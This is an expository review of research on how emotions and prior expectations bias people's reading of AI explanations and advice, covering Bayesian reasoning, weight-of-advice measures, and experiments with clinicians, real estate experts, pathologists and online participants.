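# Emotion-Induced Confirmation Bias in Reading AI Explanations and Advice

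## Expectations, feelings and AI explanations: the background

Emotion-induced confirmation bias is a proposed effect in which a change in feeling, with the evidence held fixed, makes a person read an explanation or advice as agreeing more with what they already expect. Richter, Schütze and colleagues (2025) used the name in *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention*, which reports an experiment on fear, happiness and the explanations of an AI system. Psychologists have studied confirmation bias itself for much longer, mostly in settings without AI.

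In a hypothetical case, a fifty-year-old man who has been anxious all week enters his details into a health app. An AI system estimates that his risk of heart disease is slightly above average for his age and lists the reasons. His blood pressure and his father's heart attack raised the estimate, while his normal cholesterol and the fact that he has never smoked lowered it. When he tells his wife about the result a few days later, he remembers his cholesterol as one of the factors that raised the estimate.

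The worry may have changed how he read the list. But perhaps a doctor warned him about cholesterol years ago, so he expected bad news about it and would have made the same mistake when calm. Or he might have forgotten whether the item was good or bad news and guessed. One misremembered reason isn't enough to tell these possibilities apart. Researchers would need to compare people who see the same explanation in different emotional states, and find out what each of them took from it.

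### What AI explanations and advice look like

A system that outputs only a verdict gives its user little to check. Researchers in explainable AI, or XAI, want such systems to also give reasons that people without technical training can follow. One common form is the feature-based explanation, which lists the features (inputs such as age or blood pressure) behind an output and the direction in which each pushed it. The man's list is an example, as is the display in the experiment by Richter and colleagues, where a virtual robot called Flobi estimated each participant's appetite for risk from a questionnaire. A red arrow marked an answer that lowered the estimate, and a blue arrow marked one that raised it, while Flobi gave the reason aloud: "Because your political orientation is rather left, you are presumably less risk friendly."

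Designers have to decide how much of an AI explanation to show. *Human Factors in XAI* (Lammert, 2025), a dissertation on emotion and AI advice, describes one version that lists every contributing feature and a shorter one that lists the top three. Two other versions list no features. One presents the recommendation in a prescriptive tone, and the other suggests that feelings may have influenced the user's first decision and invites the user to reconsider.

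Other explanations come as ordinary sentences. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) wrote short spoken explanations for a simulated AI symptom checker. Each names a diagnosis and ties it to the symptoms in two or three sentences, for instance by noting that the trouble began right after a large meal. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants saw an AI prediction with a natural-language explanation and then had to pick out the features it had highlighted, so that the researchers could check that they had read it.

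Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain may get several paragraphs in which reasons, exceptions and hedges run together, and can then ask follow-up questions. The model generates the reasons as text, just as it generates the answer, and nothing guarantees that they match the computation behind the answer. Misreading is also harder to detect in text than in an explanation that uses arrows. An arrow points one way or the other, so a researcher can check whether a reader remembers it correctly. With a sentence like "this is usually harmless but can occasionally be serious", readers decide for themselves which half matters more, and two of them can come away with quite different impressions without either making an identifiable error.

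Designers hoped that the reasons given in all these forms would help people judge advice case by case. A doctor who sees that an estimate rests on a wrongly entered age can reject it, while one who sees that it rests on a test result they had overlooked has good reason to change their mind. Lammert describes the aim of XAI as well-informed and independent decisions. Richter and colleagues add that designers meant explanations to help users avoid cognitive biases, including confirmation bias, and that most of this work assumed a rational decision maker guided purely by logic. But if expectations and moods affect how people read the reasons, they can misread the explanation as well as the advice, and confirmation bias can affect how they read explanations meant to prevent it.

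### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias means seeking, interpreting or remembering information in a way that favours what one already believes or expects, beyond what the evidence warrants. The usual reference is Nickerson's (1998) review, *Confirmation Bias*. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues apply it to AI advice under the headings of search, interpretation and memory.

Confirmation bias can first affect how people search for evidence. A buyer who suspects that a make of car is unreliable searches online for its name and "gearbox failure", and finds reports of such failures. The bias can also affect how people interpret evidence they already have. A manager reads a two-line email from a difficult employee as curt, but would have read the same email from a favourite as efficient. Long afterwards, the bias can distort memory. Someone convinced that it always rains on holiday can describe the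 wet fortnight in Wales in detail but has forgotten the dry summers before and after it.

When an AI explanation is a fixed list of reasons, confirmation bias mainly affects how readers interpret and remember them, because the system has already selected what they will see. With a chatbot, the bias can also affect what information users search for, because they choose the next question.

Nickerson takes confirmation bias to be mostly unwitting. Psychologists do not usually use the term for deliberately building a one-sided case, as a defence lawyer does by presenting only the favourable facts. Nickerson also distinguishes a motivated form, in which people defend a belief they wish to keep, from an unmotivated form, in which they treat the evidence unevenly despite having no stake in the answer. The man with the app does not want heart disease. If he reads the list as worse than it was, he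 is confirming something he fears, so wishful thinking is a poor description of his mistake.

The definition includes the words "beyond what the evidence warrants" because having an expectation, or letting it count towards a conclusion, is not a bias. Nickerson uses the likelihood ratio to explain how much a piece of evidence should count, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

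Suppose the man gives himself a 10% chance of heart disease and then notices that he is tired. Suppose also that 60% of people with the disease are tired, as are 50% of people without it (these figures are made up). The ratio is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, so his odds rise only from 1:9 to 1.2:9, a chance of about 12%. But if he considers only the first figure, that people with heart disease are often tired, the symptom seems to fit his fear and he may put his chance far above 12%. Neglecting the second figure requires no emotion, and Nickerson reports an argument by other psychologists that this neglect explains much apparent confirmation bias.

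### Two ways to describe a feeling

Researchers most often describe feelings on two scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how activated or calm the person is. Panic before an operation and gloom are both unpleasant, but panic is high in arousal and gloom is low. Delight at a job offer and contentment after dinner are both pleasant, but delight is higher in arousal. Arousal is therefore not just the strength of a good or bad feeling, since a person can be very miserable with little arousal.

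Scales of pleasantness and activation don't capture every difference between emotions. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and activated, yet an angry person and a frightened one may see the same situation very differently. Lerner, Li and colleagues (2014) therefore argue in *Emotion and Decision Making* that researchers should study specific emotions and not only their valence. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016) also separate emotions from moods in *The Arithmetic of Emotion*. An emotion is intense and about something in particular, whereas a mood is milder, lasts longer and need not be about anything.

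An incidental emotion is one that a person brings to the task from elsewhere, while an integral emotion is caused by the task, the advice or the explanation. *The role of emotions in cancer patients' decision-making* gives the example of a patient who is afraid because of the diagnosis and still angry after an argument with a spouse. When the patient weighs up treatments, the fear is integral and the anger is incidental. The fear may carry useful information about what is at stake. The argument has no bearing on which treatment is better, but the anger may still affect how the patient takes in the options.

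Papers on AI explanations often use other names for incidental and integral emotions. Richter and colleagues call incidental emotions "task-unrelated" or "prior" and integral emotions "task-related". The man's worry is incidental if it came from rumours of redundancies at work, and integral if it arose as he read the risk estimate. Real health worries do not always fit just one category. Many people open a symptom checker because they already fear a particular illness, so their fear predates the explanation but is about the same subject.

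### How researchers induce and measure feelings

Comparing anxious users with calm ones would not settle much, since anxious people may also be in worse health, or more pessimistic to begin with. Experimenters therefore use emotion induction, a procedure that puts participants in a chosen emotional state, and assign people to the different states by chance. Zhang, Yu and Barrett (2014), in *How does this make you feel?*, compare four ways to do it:

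- Participants recall and write down the angriest or funniest event they can think of while suitable music plays.
- They listen to a recorded scene, such as a birthday surprise or a stranger cutting in line, and imagine themselves in it.
- They watch a series of emotional pictures with music.
- They take up the face, posture and tone of voice of a happy or an angry person.

Recall is popular because it needs no special materials and each participant supplies an event that mattered personally. Richter and colleagues gave people five minutes to mentally replay a frightening or happy experience. The method is not very precise, however. *Detecting sources of anger in automated driving* notes that a memory chosen to produce anger can also stir up sadness, so experimenters have to check which emotion participants actually felt.

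The simplest way to find out how people feel is to ask them. Zhang and colleagues used two questions, "How pleasant are you currently feeling?" and "How aroused are you currently feeling?", each with a scale from 1 to 9. The Self-Assessment Manikin uses pictures for the same purpose. Self-report is easy to collect and measures the experience directly, but it depends on people noticing their feelings and reporting them candidly. It also captures feelings only at the moment of the question, and people can't fill in a scale while listening to an explanation without losing track of what is being said.

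Sensors can continuously record physical signals such as heart rate and heart rate variability, the variation in time between beats. These signals mostly reflect arousal, and a racing heart alone does not show whether a person is frightened or thrilled. Facial analysis software scores video of a person's face, frame by frame, for valence, arousal or particular emotions. It can tie a reaction to the exact reason on screen at the time. Its weakness is in inferring feelings from faces, because people do not make one fixed expression for each emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examines this problem using photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Many experimenters therefore combine several measures, and then have to decide what to conclude when the measures disagree.

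### Reliance and the weight of advice

Reliance means following an AI system's advice, regardless of whether the advice is right or the person reports trusting it. Most experiments measure it with a method that researchers adopted from older work on human advisers. The participant makes a first judgment, sees the advice, and then makes a final judgment.

If the judgments are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first judgment to the advice that the person moves. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, give the formula:

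weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

If a participant first answers 4, the system advises 8, and the participant settles on 6, the weight is (6 − 4) / (8 − 4) = 0.5, because the participant moved halfway to the advice. Staying at 4 would give 0, and moving to 8 would give 1. A final answer of 3 moves away from the advice and gives −0.25, while 9 overshoots it and gives 1.25. Researchers need a rule for handling such values because the measure is meant to run from 0 to 1. For choices between categories, such as two diagnoses, they usually record only whether the person adopted the system's answer.

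The formula contains no correct answer. If the truth was 8, our participant moved too little, and if it was 4 the whole move was a mistake, but the weight is 0.5 either way. Researchers who care about the difference study appropriate reliance, which means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out four outcomes for cases in which either the person or the system, but not both, was right at the start:

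| First judgment | AI advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first judgment | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changes to the advice | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changes to the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first judgment | Incorrect self-reliance |

The table omits cases in which the person and the system agree from the start, and nobody can infer reliance from them. The weight of advice is also undefined for these cases, because its denominator is zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, which used the measure with patients, drops such answers from the analysis. The loss is small for most purposes but awkward for studying confirmation bias, because advice that matches a person's expectation is where one would look for a reader who accepts the reasons too easily.

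The measure also doesn't show whether the person understood the advice. Two people can both move from 4 to 6, one after weighing each reason and the other after glancing at the number. The man with the app might follow its advice exactly, book a check-up, and still wrongly believe that his cholesterol counted against him. To find that out, someone has to ask him about each item on the list and compare his answers with what was on the screen.

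## Confirmation bias toward AI advice when emotion plays no part

Even calm people tend to trust AI advice more when it matches what they already think. Several researchers have taken this as evidence of confirmation bias. But a careful reader should also trust such advice somewhat more, and most of the experiments are hard to interpret without knowing how much more trust is justified.

### How much agreement should count

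Imagine a doctor who is 70% sure that a patient has pneumonia, with bronchitis as the only alternative. She consults an AI system that picks the right one of the two in 80% of cases. If the patient has pneumonia, the system has an 80% chance of answering "pneumonia", and if not, a 20% chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so an answer that agrees with her multiplies her odds by four, and one that disagrees divides them by four:

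- Agreement turns odds of 7:3 into 28:3, a chance of about 90%.
- Disagreement turns odds of 7:3 into 7:12, a chance of about 37%.

This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence. After the system disagrees with her, the doctor should think bronchitis more likely and change her mind. If the same system disagrees with a colleague who started out 90% sure, his confidence should fall only to 69%, so he can reasonably keep his diagnosis. Someone who recorded only which advice he accepted would see him follow the system when it agreed with him and ignore it when it didn't, and might well call him biased.

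The calculation assumes that the doctor and the system make mistakes independently. If both rely on the same blurred X-ray, they may make the same mistake, so their agreement shouldn't raise her confidence as high as 90%.

She also needs to know the 80% figure, and people who use AI systems often have no such figure. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the system is right 80% of the time and that it is no better than a coin toss. The good system would agree with her in 62% of cases (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) and the useless one in 50%. Agreement therefore raises the chance that the system is the good one from 50% to about 55%, and disagreement lowers it to about 43%, so she has a reason to rate the system higher simply because it agreed with her. Her doubts about the system also mean that its advice should change her diagnosis less. Agreement now raises the probability of pneumonia from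 70% to about 81%, and disagreement lowers it only to 56%, so she can stick to pneumonia against the system's advice without any bias.

She is checking the system's answers against her own, which are right 70% of the time. Agreement is therefore some evidence that the system is accurate, but less than she would like. If she were only guessing, it would be no evidence at all, because both systems would agree with her half the time. People who overrate their own judgment will therefore overrate systems that share their mistakes, even if the rest of their reasoning is sound.

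A reader shows confirmation bias when they give contrary advice less weight than its reliability warrants. Suppose the doctor knows the system is right 80% of the time. When it agrees with her, her confidence rises from 70% to 90%, as it should. When it disagrees, her confidence falls only to 60%, which would be the right response if the system were accurate about 61% of the time.

Readers can also give too much weight to advice that agrees with them. In its guidance on AI, Health Education England, a training body for the English health service, uses "confirmation bias" for uncritically accepting advice that fits a clinician's intuition and "rejection bias" for dismissing contrary advice without due consideration. Both errors fit the usual definition of confirmation bias.

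To detect either error, researchers need to know what people thought beforehand, how sure they were, how reliable the system was, and what people knew about its reliability, but few experiments record all four.

### Clinicians and advice that agrees with them

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental health professionals and psychology students written cases with assessments and triage recommendations (how urgently patients need care, and what kind) from a mock AI system. Participants were more likely to trust and accept a recommendation that matched their own initial diagnosis. Those who reported more expertise were also more sceptical of the system when its output differed from their judgment.

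Bashkirova and Krpan interpret this as confirmation bias, but both findings would be expected without it, as in the pneumonia example. A psychologist who doesn't know how good the system is should trust it more when it agrees with her, and the surer she is of her diagnosis, the less it should change her mind. People who claim expertise may still be overconfident. Finding out would require comparing how much participants trusted the recommendations with how often such recommendations are right.

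Decision times are another possible sign of bias. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, timed 23 healthcare professionals as they decided whether to admit or discharge ten fictional cancer patients with COVID-19. A tool called CORONET gave a recommendation for each patient. For the first five patients the clinicians saw only the recommendation and a severity score. For the other five they also saw an explanation, which included a chart of the features behind the score. They decided faster when they agreed with the tool, and the gap was much wider when they had an explanation:

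| What the clinician saw | Median time when agreeing with the tool | Median time when going against it |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 48 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Score and explanation | 38 seconds | 84 seconds |

Wysocki and colleagues see a risk of confirmation bias here, because the explanation may have reassured clinicians who already agreed with the tool. But disagreement is a good reason to slow down and check. Clinicians would also decide quickly and agree with the tool when the case was easy. Everyone saw the cases in the same order, with the explanations last, so practice could account for some of the extra speed.

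A bigger problem is that the researchers didn't record what the clinicians thought before they saw the recommendation, so some of those who "agreed" with the tool may have had no opinion until they read it. The clinicians did trust the tool too much in some cases. The researchers designed two cases so that it would wrongly recommend discharge, and 15 of the 23 clinicians followed it in one and 11 in the other. Psychologists call this automation bias, which means giving a machine's advice too much weight whether or not it fits what one already thinks.

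### Explanations that fit and explanations that clash

A reader can accept an AI system's conclusion and still disagree with some of its reasons. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, used this to test for bias more directly. They asked 153 experts from the German real estate industry how much the city, a balcony and the share of Green voters in the district raised or lowered an apartment's price. Some of the experts then priced eight apartments using an AI system's predictions and explanations that showed each feature's contribution in euros. Others saw only the predictions or had no help. Afterwards, all the experts estimated the effects of the three features again.

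Predictions alone had no detectable effect on the experts' beliefs. Experts who also saw explanations changed their beliefs by an average of 299 euros per feature, compared with 165 euros for those who saw only predictions. They also learned selectively. Bauer and colleagues estimated how much the displayed figures influenced the experts' later beliefs, on a scale from 0 (no influence) to 1 (the expert adopted the figure). The influence was about 0.30 when the explanation contradicted an expert's belief about whether a feature raised or lowered the price, and 0.47 when it confirmed that belief. The difference was larger for beliefs that experts held with high confidence (0.15 against 0.45) and wasn't statistically significant for less confident beliefs.

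Bauer and colleagues argue that someone following Bayes' rule would give an explanation the same weight in both cases. That is true only if the reader's trust in the system is fixed. An agent who has sold flats for twenty years and reads that a balcony lowers the price learns something about the system as well as about balconies, and may sensibly discount what it says. An agent with no firm view on balconies has much less reason to do so. Sensible caution about an unfamiliar system would therefore also produce a large difference for confident beliefs and little or none for tentative ones. The result fits confirmation bias but doesn't rule out such caution as the explanation.

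Their other experiment gives better evidence of a real mistake. 607 laypeople played an investment game, deciding whether to entrust money to borrowers who were each described by ten characteristics, such as patience and competitiveness. An AI system predicted whether each borrower would repay, and some participants also saw an explanation. People were already wary of very competitive borrowers, and the explanations confirmed that competitiveness counted against repayment. Participants who saw explanations overruled 46.5% of the favourable predictions about the most competitive borrowers, compared with 21.2% for those who saw only the predictions. The group that saw explanations also made the more profitable choice less often in these cases (53.5% against 78.9%).

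The favourable predictions had already taken competitiveness into account, so participants who overruled them because of competitiveness were counting the same evidence twice. Doubts about the system don't justify this, because it makes little sense to believe the explanation but reject the prediction it explains.

Participants kept giving competitiveness extra weight after the explanations were removed. They gave agreeableness, the trait they had relied on most at the start, 45% less weight while they could see explanations indicating that it hardly mattered, but went back to relying on it afterwards. Participants seem to have kept the lessons they liked, but they may also have partly remembered what stood out on the screen. The explanations used the length of coloured bars to show importance, so competitiveness had a long bar and agreeableness a short one.

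Professionals also seem to feel more confident when an explanation matches their own reasoning. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, ran a field experiment at six job centres of a European public employment agency. Counsellors saw an algorithm's estimate of each jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment, kept or changed it, and rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. At three of the centres, they also saw the six features that contributed most to the estimate.

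The list raised confidence when at least four of its six features were ones that counsellors themselves seemed to rely on, such as age or receipt of a social integration subsidy. Compared with cases where none matched, confidence was 0.28 points higher than the pattern at the other three centres would predict. Compared with cases where two or fewer matched, the difference was only 0.03 points on a five-point scale. The researchers also had to infer what counsellors believed from their pooled final assessments, which the counsellors made after seeing the algorithm's estimate. Wan and colleagues worry that a counsellor might favour one of two jobseekers for whom the estimates are equally good because one explanation sounds more familiar. That could happen, but the confidence ratings don't show whether the familiar-sounding estimates were no better than the rest.

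There is also evidence that explanations can counter confirmation bias. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology*, had 4,302 people recruited online judge whether excerpts from radiology reports described something normal or abnormal. Explanations made people more likely to abandon a wrong first impression, even when the AI recommendation was also wrong, perhaps because a poor explanation exposes a poor recommendation and leads the reader to reconsider. Explanations helped most when people had little confidence in their own judgment or when the AI's confidence in its prediction was high, which is consistent with Bayes' rule.

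These participants probably had few firm beliefs about radiology, whereas the real estate experts resisted contrary explanations mainly where they felt sure. That may be why people held to their views in the real estate experiment but were willing to change them in the radiology one. If so, a specialist and a patient reading the same explanation would probably show different amounts of bias.

### When the advice supplies the expectation

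People sometimes have no view of their own until an AI system gives them one, and then they look for evidence. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight*, studied this with 106 freelancers in Britain. (Scalable oversight is research on how people can check the work of AI systems more capable than themselves.) The participants answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first gave a probability for each option. They then read an answer with reasons from OpenAI's GPT-4 and gave new probabilities. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI help, and gave probabilities a third time.

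Recchia and colleagues told participants that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It answered 75% of the questions correctly. Researching its answers made participants more confident in them, including the wrong ones, even in a second wave of the experiment that offered an extra $15 for each correct answer. The researchers suspect that people grew more confident in a conclusion whenever they confirmed any of the claims behind it, perhaps even just a correct definition in a bad legal argument.

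This is stronger evidence than a preference for agreeable advice, because the participants had the time and means to find the mistakes. Their 20 minutes of research helped a little, in that they moved less toward wrong answers than toward right ones, but ideally it would have made them less sure of the wrong answers on average. But the internet may also be misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, in which case even an impartial search could end in misplaced confidence.

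Measuring how GPT-4's answers affected people's searches requires a comparison with people who researched the same questions without those answers. The study had only ten such people. They got 73% of the questions right, about the same as everyone else. But two of them did better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two did worse than nearly all of them, so the group is too small and too varied to show that effect.

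Another experiment in the same paper suggests that people can weigh AI advice fairly well overall. Each of 192 people discussed four questions with an older model, GPT-3.5, whose answer was right for three of the four. On average, they gave the model's answer a probability of 53% before the conversation and 81% afterwards. Starting from 53%, Bayes' rule gives 77% for advice that is right three times in four. Averages can hide a lot of individual error, but these don't suggest that people generally ignored the model or accepted whatever it told them.

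*Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions* (Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary results from an experiment in which people evaluated short pieces of information, some of them with help from generative AI. Participants' overall beliefs continued to favour what they had thought at the start, and neither working with the AI nor guidance on how to prompt it made a significant difference. Participants seem to have brought this bias to the experiment. However, an early study can easily miss a small effect, so AI help could still slightly reduce or increase such bias.

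### Pathologists with and without a countdown

Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, and they often disagree. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate this percentage for 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task on the same images with predictions from a working AI model. The model detected cells very accurately in about half of the images and made many errors in others.

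The researchers were looking for "false confirmation", Rosenbacke's (2025) term for errors in which a clinician is wrong and an AI system wrongly agrees. Rosbach and colleagues report that in an earlier study by Rosenbacke, physicians assessing the risk of recurring ear infections almost never revised a wrong judgment once the AI had confirmed it, and that these cases made up two-thirds of all their errors. False confirmation is dangerous, but it can happen to an unbiased doctor too. If the patient in the earlier example really has bronchitis, and the system makes the same mistake as the doctor, Bayes' rule still raises the doctor's confidence in the wrong diagnosis from 70% to 90%.

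Rosbach and colleagues first examined cases in which the expert's first estimate, the AI prediction and the final estimate were all too high or all too low. The further the prediction was from the first estimate, the further the final estimate was from the prediction, with a slope of 0.61. This alone proves little, because an expert who moved 39% of the way to every prediction would produce the same slope.

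The researchers recognized this problem and compared how much weight the experts gave to predictions near their first estimate and to more distant ones. When the prediction was within 15 percentage points, it had a weight of 0.60 in the final estimate, and the expert's first estimate had 0.25. When it was further away, the prediction had a weight of 0.43 and the first estimate had 0.47. The experts were also more confident after a nearby prediction (3.87 on a five-point scale) than after a distant one (3.24).

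Being more confident after agreement is reasonable, and giving distant predictions less weight may be too, since the model was wrong often enough that a figure far from an expert's own could well be a mistake. The analysis also skews the comparison by including only final estimates that were wrong by more than five points. An expert who dropped a poor first estimate in favour of a distant but accurate prediction would have ended up close to the truth and been left out, which removes some of the cases in which contrary advice had the most influence. Even so, the experts moved on average 55% of the way to nearby predictions and 49% of the way to distant ones, which is not a large gap.

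For half of the images in each round, the pathologists worked against a ten-second countdown, and the image blurred after three-quarters of that time. The slope fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it. The pathologists also followed the AI more overall under time pressure, moving 55% of the way to its predictions, compared with 49% without it. Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to strengthen the bias, since people in a hurry tend to fall back on what they already believe. Earlier studies of criminal investigators and of legal judgments had found that effect, but a study of software testers had not.

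Rosbach and colleagues suggest that automation bias took over, with the experts accepting predictions more readily whether or not they agreed with them. The two results may reflect the same effect, because anyone who moves further toward every prediction will have a lower slope. It is therefore unclear whether the countdown reduced confirmation bias or only made the experts rely more on the model.

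None of the experimenters in these studies tried to change how people felt. The countdown comes closest, since it may have made the pathologists tense, but nobody measured whether it did. When short of time, the pathologists moved further away from their own first estimates, which suggests that not every kind of strain makes people cling to their expectations.

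## What makes a confirmation bias emotion-induced

The man with the health app may show some confirmation bias even when he is calm. His bias is emotion-induced only to the extent that anxiety makes the same list seem to agree more with what he expects.

This definition doesn't specify where his expectation comes from. He may have expected bad news about his cholesterol for years, with the anxiety making him hold that belief more firmly. Or the anxiety itself may make him expect bad news. He may also favour whatever explanation shows that he was right to be anxious. The same name can cover all three cases, but they call for different experiments and probably different remedies.

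### Clinging to an existing belief

A woman has believed for years that her headaches come from poor eyesight. A symptom checker suggests muscle tension instead and gives its reasons. On an ordinary day she finds the reasons a bit weak, but on a day when she is already irritable she finds them absurd. Her belief is the same on both days, but the irritation makes her defend it harder.

Dickinson (2022), in *Political Ideology, Mood Response, and the Confirmation Bias*, predicted that people in a worse mood would give less weight to political statements that contradicted their views. In one task on American politics, 611 liberals and conservatives rated how serious they thought crime, climate change and other problems were. For each problem, they then read a statement that made it sound more or less serious, reported their mood, and rated the problem again. Political information that contradicted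 people's views put them in a much worse mood. The data also gave some support to the prediction, though less consistently across tasks.

Even a consistent result would have been hard to interpret, because Dickinson measured people's moods after they read the statements. Someone who cares a lot about gun rights will probably resent a contrary statement more than other people do, and will also be less willing to change their mind. Mood could then predict stubbornness without causing it. Putting some people in a bad mood before they read anything would avoid this problem.

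### Expecting what the feeling suggests

Anxiety can also affect someone who has no opinion yet. In psychology, emotional reasoning means treating a feeling as evidence about the world. The review *Is there evidence that emotional reasoning processing underlies emotional disorders in adults?* gives the example "if I feel anxious, that means there must be danger". *Emotional Reasoning and Psychopathology* describes experiments in which Arntz and colleagues asked people to rate the danger in short scripts that varied both the objective signs of danger and the emotional response. Patients with anxiety disorders inferred danger from the anxious response, while people without them relied mainly on the objective information.

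A person may open a health app expecting bad news simply because they feel uneasy. This becomes confirmation bias if they also take mixed or neutral reasons in the app's explanation as proof that they were right to worry. If they weigh the explanation correctly, they aren't showing confirmation bias, even though they will end up gloomier than a calm person because they started out gloomier.

This second step may not require emotion. *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research* argues that several biases that psychologists have studied separately come from a basic prior belief combined with a tendency to process information in line with it. If so, a feeling would only have to supply the belief, and ordinary confirmation bias would then shape how the person processes information.

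Fear could also replace one expectation with another. A man who was sure of good news, and would have read the list too favourably, may become sure of bad news and read it too unfavourably. His bias has changed direction but is no stronger. Whether to call it emotion-induced is partly a matter of definition, because the fear caused this particular mistake but he would have made a different one without it.

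There is some evidence from children that fear and the search for negative information increase each other. Remmerswaal, Huijding and colleagues (2014), in *Cognitive bias in action*, told 171 schoolchildren something threatening, ambiguous or positive about an animal they had never heard of. The children then chose what else to find out about it and reported their fear several times. When their fear rose, they then looked for more negative information, which made them more afraid. But the children who heard that the animal was threatening also had a good reason to think it dangerous, so it's hard to say how much of the searching was due to fear and how much to belief.

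Some unpleasant feelings may not have this effect. *Two Reasoning Strategies in Patients With Psychological Illnesses* reports that anxiety led people to reason in a way that confirmed the danger, while guilt led them to try to refute it. An experiment on fear may therefore be weak evidence about guilt, or about bad moods in general.

Fear is useful to study because it separates what people expect from what they want. In politics the two usually go together. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, explain that a voter may readily believe good news about a favourite policy because she wants it to work or because she already thought it did. A frightened patient expects bad news but hopes for good, so if he dismisses an alarming explanation, wishful thinking is a more likely cause than his prior expectations.

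### Justifying the feeling

Patterson, Operskalski and Barbey (2015), in *Motivated explanation*, use "emotional confirmation bias" to mean something different. They suggest that people tend to favour explanations and beliefs that confirm their emotional response to a person or event, including its strength and duration.

Their example, borrowed from experiments on reasoning by Johnson-Laird and colleagues, is a man called Paolo. He has gone to get the car and should be back in five minutes, but he doesn't appear. He may be late because he is stuck in traffic, can't find the car, or has run off to Buenos Aires with his secretary. But a friend who is angry with him will be receptive to the idea that he is taking his time and doesn't care who has to wait, because that would make the anger reasonable.

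Patterson and colleagues divide explaining into nine mental processes and expect emotion to affect some much more than others, with strong effects on memory search, the weighing of evidence and judgments of credibility. The angry friend would easily remember other times when Paolo was late, give them more weight than the roadworks near the car park, and find the selfish explanation more believable. Patterson and colleagues consider credibility especially vulnerable because people judge it largely by intuition, often when nothing else settles the matter.

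They expect judgments of simplicity, breadth and depth to be relatively resistant to emotion. An explanation is simpler if it needs fewer assumptions, broader if it accounts for more, and deeper if it gives more detail or identifies more basic causes. Even a furious friend can see that a traffic jam requires fewer assumptions than a secret affair and a flight to Argentina. If they are right, a frightened patient might see that one diagnosis accounts for more of his symptoms than another and still badly misjudge which is more believable.

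The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people reach the conclusions they want only when they can build a case that might persuade a dispassionate observer. Patterson and colleagues think that rage, jealousy or hatred can override this limit. They suspect that such extreme bias fades along with the emotion, so that people later admit they overreacted. The psychologist Paul Ekman describes a similar "refractory" state, in which people temporarily can't take in information that doesn't fit or justify what they are feeling. For example, a man who is furious about an insult may not register the apology that follows it.

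Patterson and colleagues offered this as a proposal for others to test. They reviewed research on motivation, memory and the brain but reported no experiment on emotional confirmation bias. They noted that anecdotes about it are all too easy to find, and called for experiments that change people's emotions while keeping everything else the same.

Their proposal only partly overlaps with emotion-induced confirmation bias, because the explanation that justifies a feeling may not be the one a person expected. For example, a woman might go to hospital in a panic about chest pain and believe a nurse who tells her it is probably indigestion. When a symptom checker gives the same diagnosis, she dwells on its note that indigestion can feel like a heart attack, because this means she wasn't silly to panic. She is reading selectively in favour of her fright rather than her expectation that she has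 indigestion.

### Comparison with cognitive confirmation bias

Cognitive confirmation bias can start with just a guess. In a task that Nickerson describes, the experimenter presents the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and asks people to find the rule behind them by proposing other sets of three. Many people guess "successive even numbers" and then propose only sets that fit, such as 8, 10 and 12, so they never find out that the rule might be any three increasing numbers. They had no opinion about the rule before the task, and little depends on whether their guess is right.

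The biases that involve emotion should behave differently, at least in theory:

| Type of bias | What starts it | Does it need a prior opinion? | Should it fade with the feeling? | What should remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive confirmation bias | A belief or a guess | No, a guess is enough | No, since it doesn't depend on one | Considering alternatives, or correcting the belief |
| Emotion strengthens the defence of a belief | A feeling on top of a belief | Yes | Only the extra bias | Calm removes the extra bias, and the rest remains |
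| Emotion supplies the expectation | A feeling | No | Yes, unless the expectation has become a belief | Calm, or information that corrects the expectation |
| People justify the feeling | A feeling about a person or event | No | Yes | Calm, or some other justification for the feeling |

A feeling can fade while the conclusion it led to remains. The man with the app may be calm a week later and still believe that his cholesterol counted against him. When he next opens the app, he will expect bad news about his cholesterol, and an experimenter who met him then would see only cognitive confirmation bias. Patterson and colleagues raise a similar question about people who change their attitudes to relieve discomfort, and recommend following them over time to see whether the change lasts.

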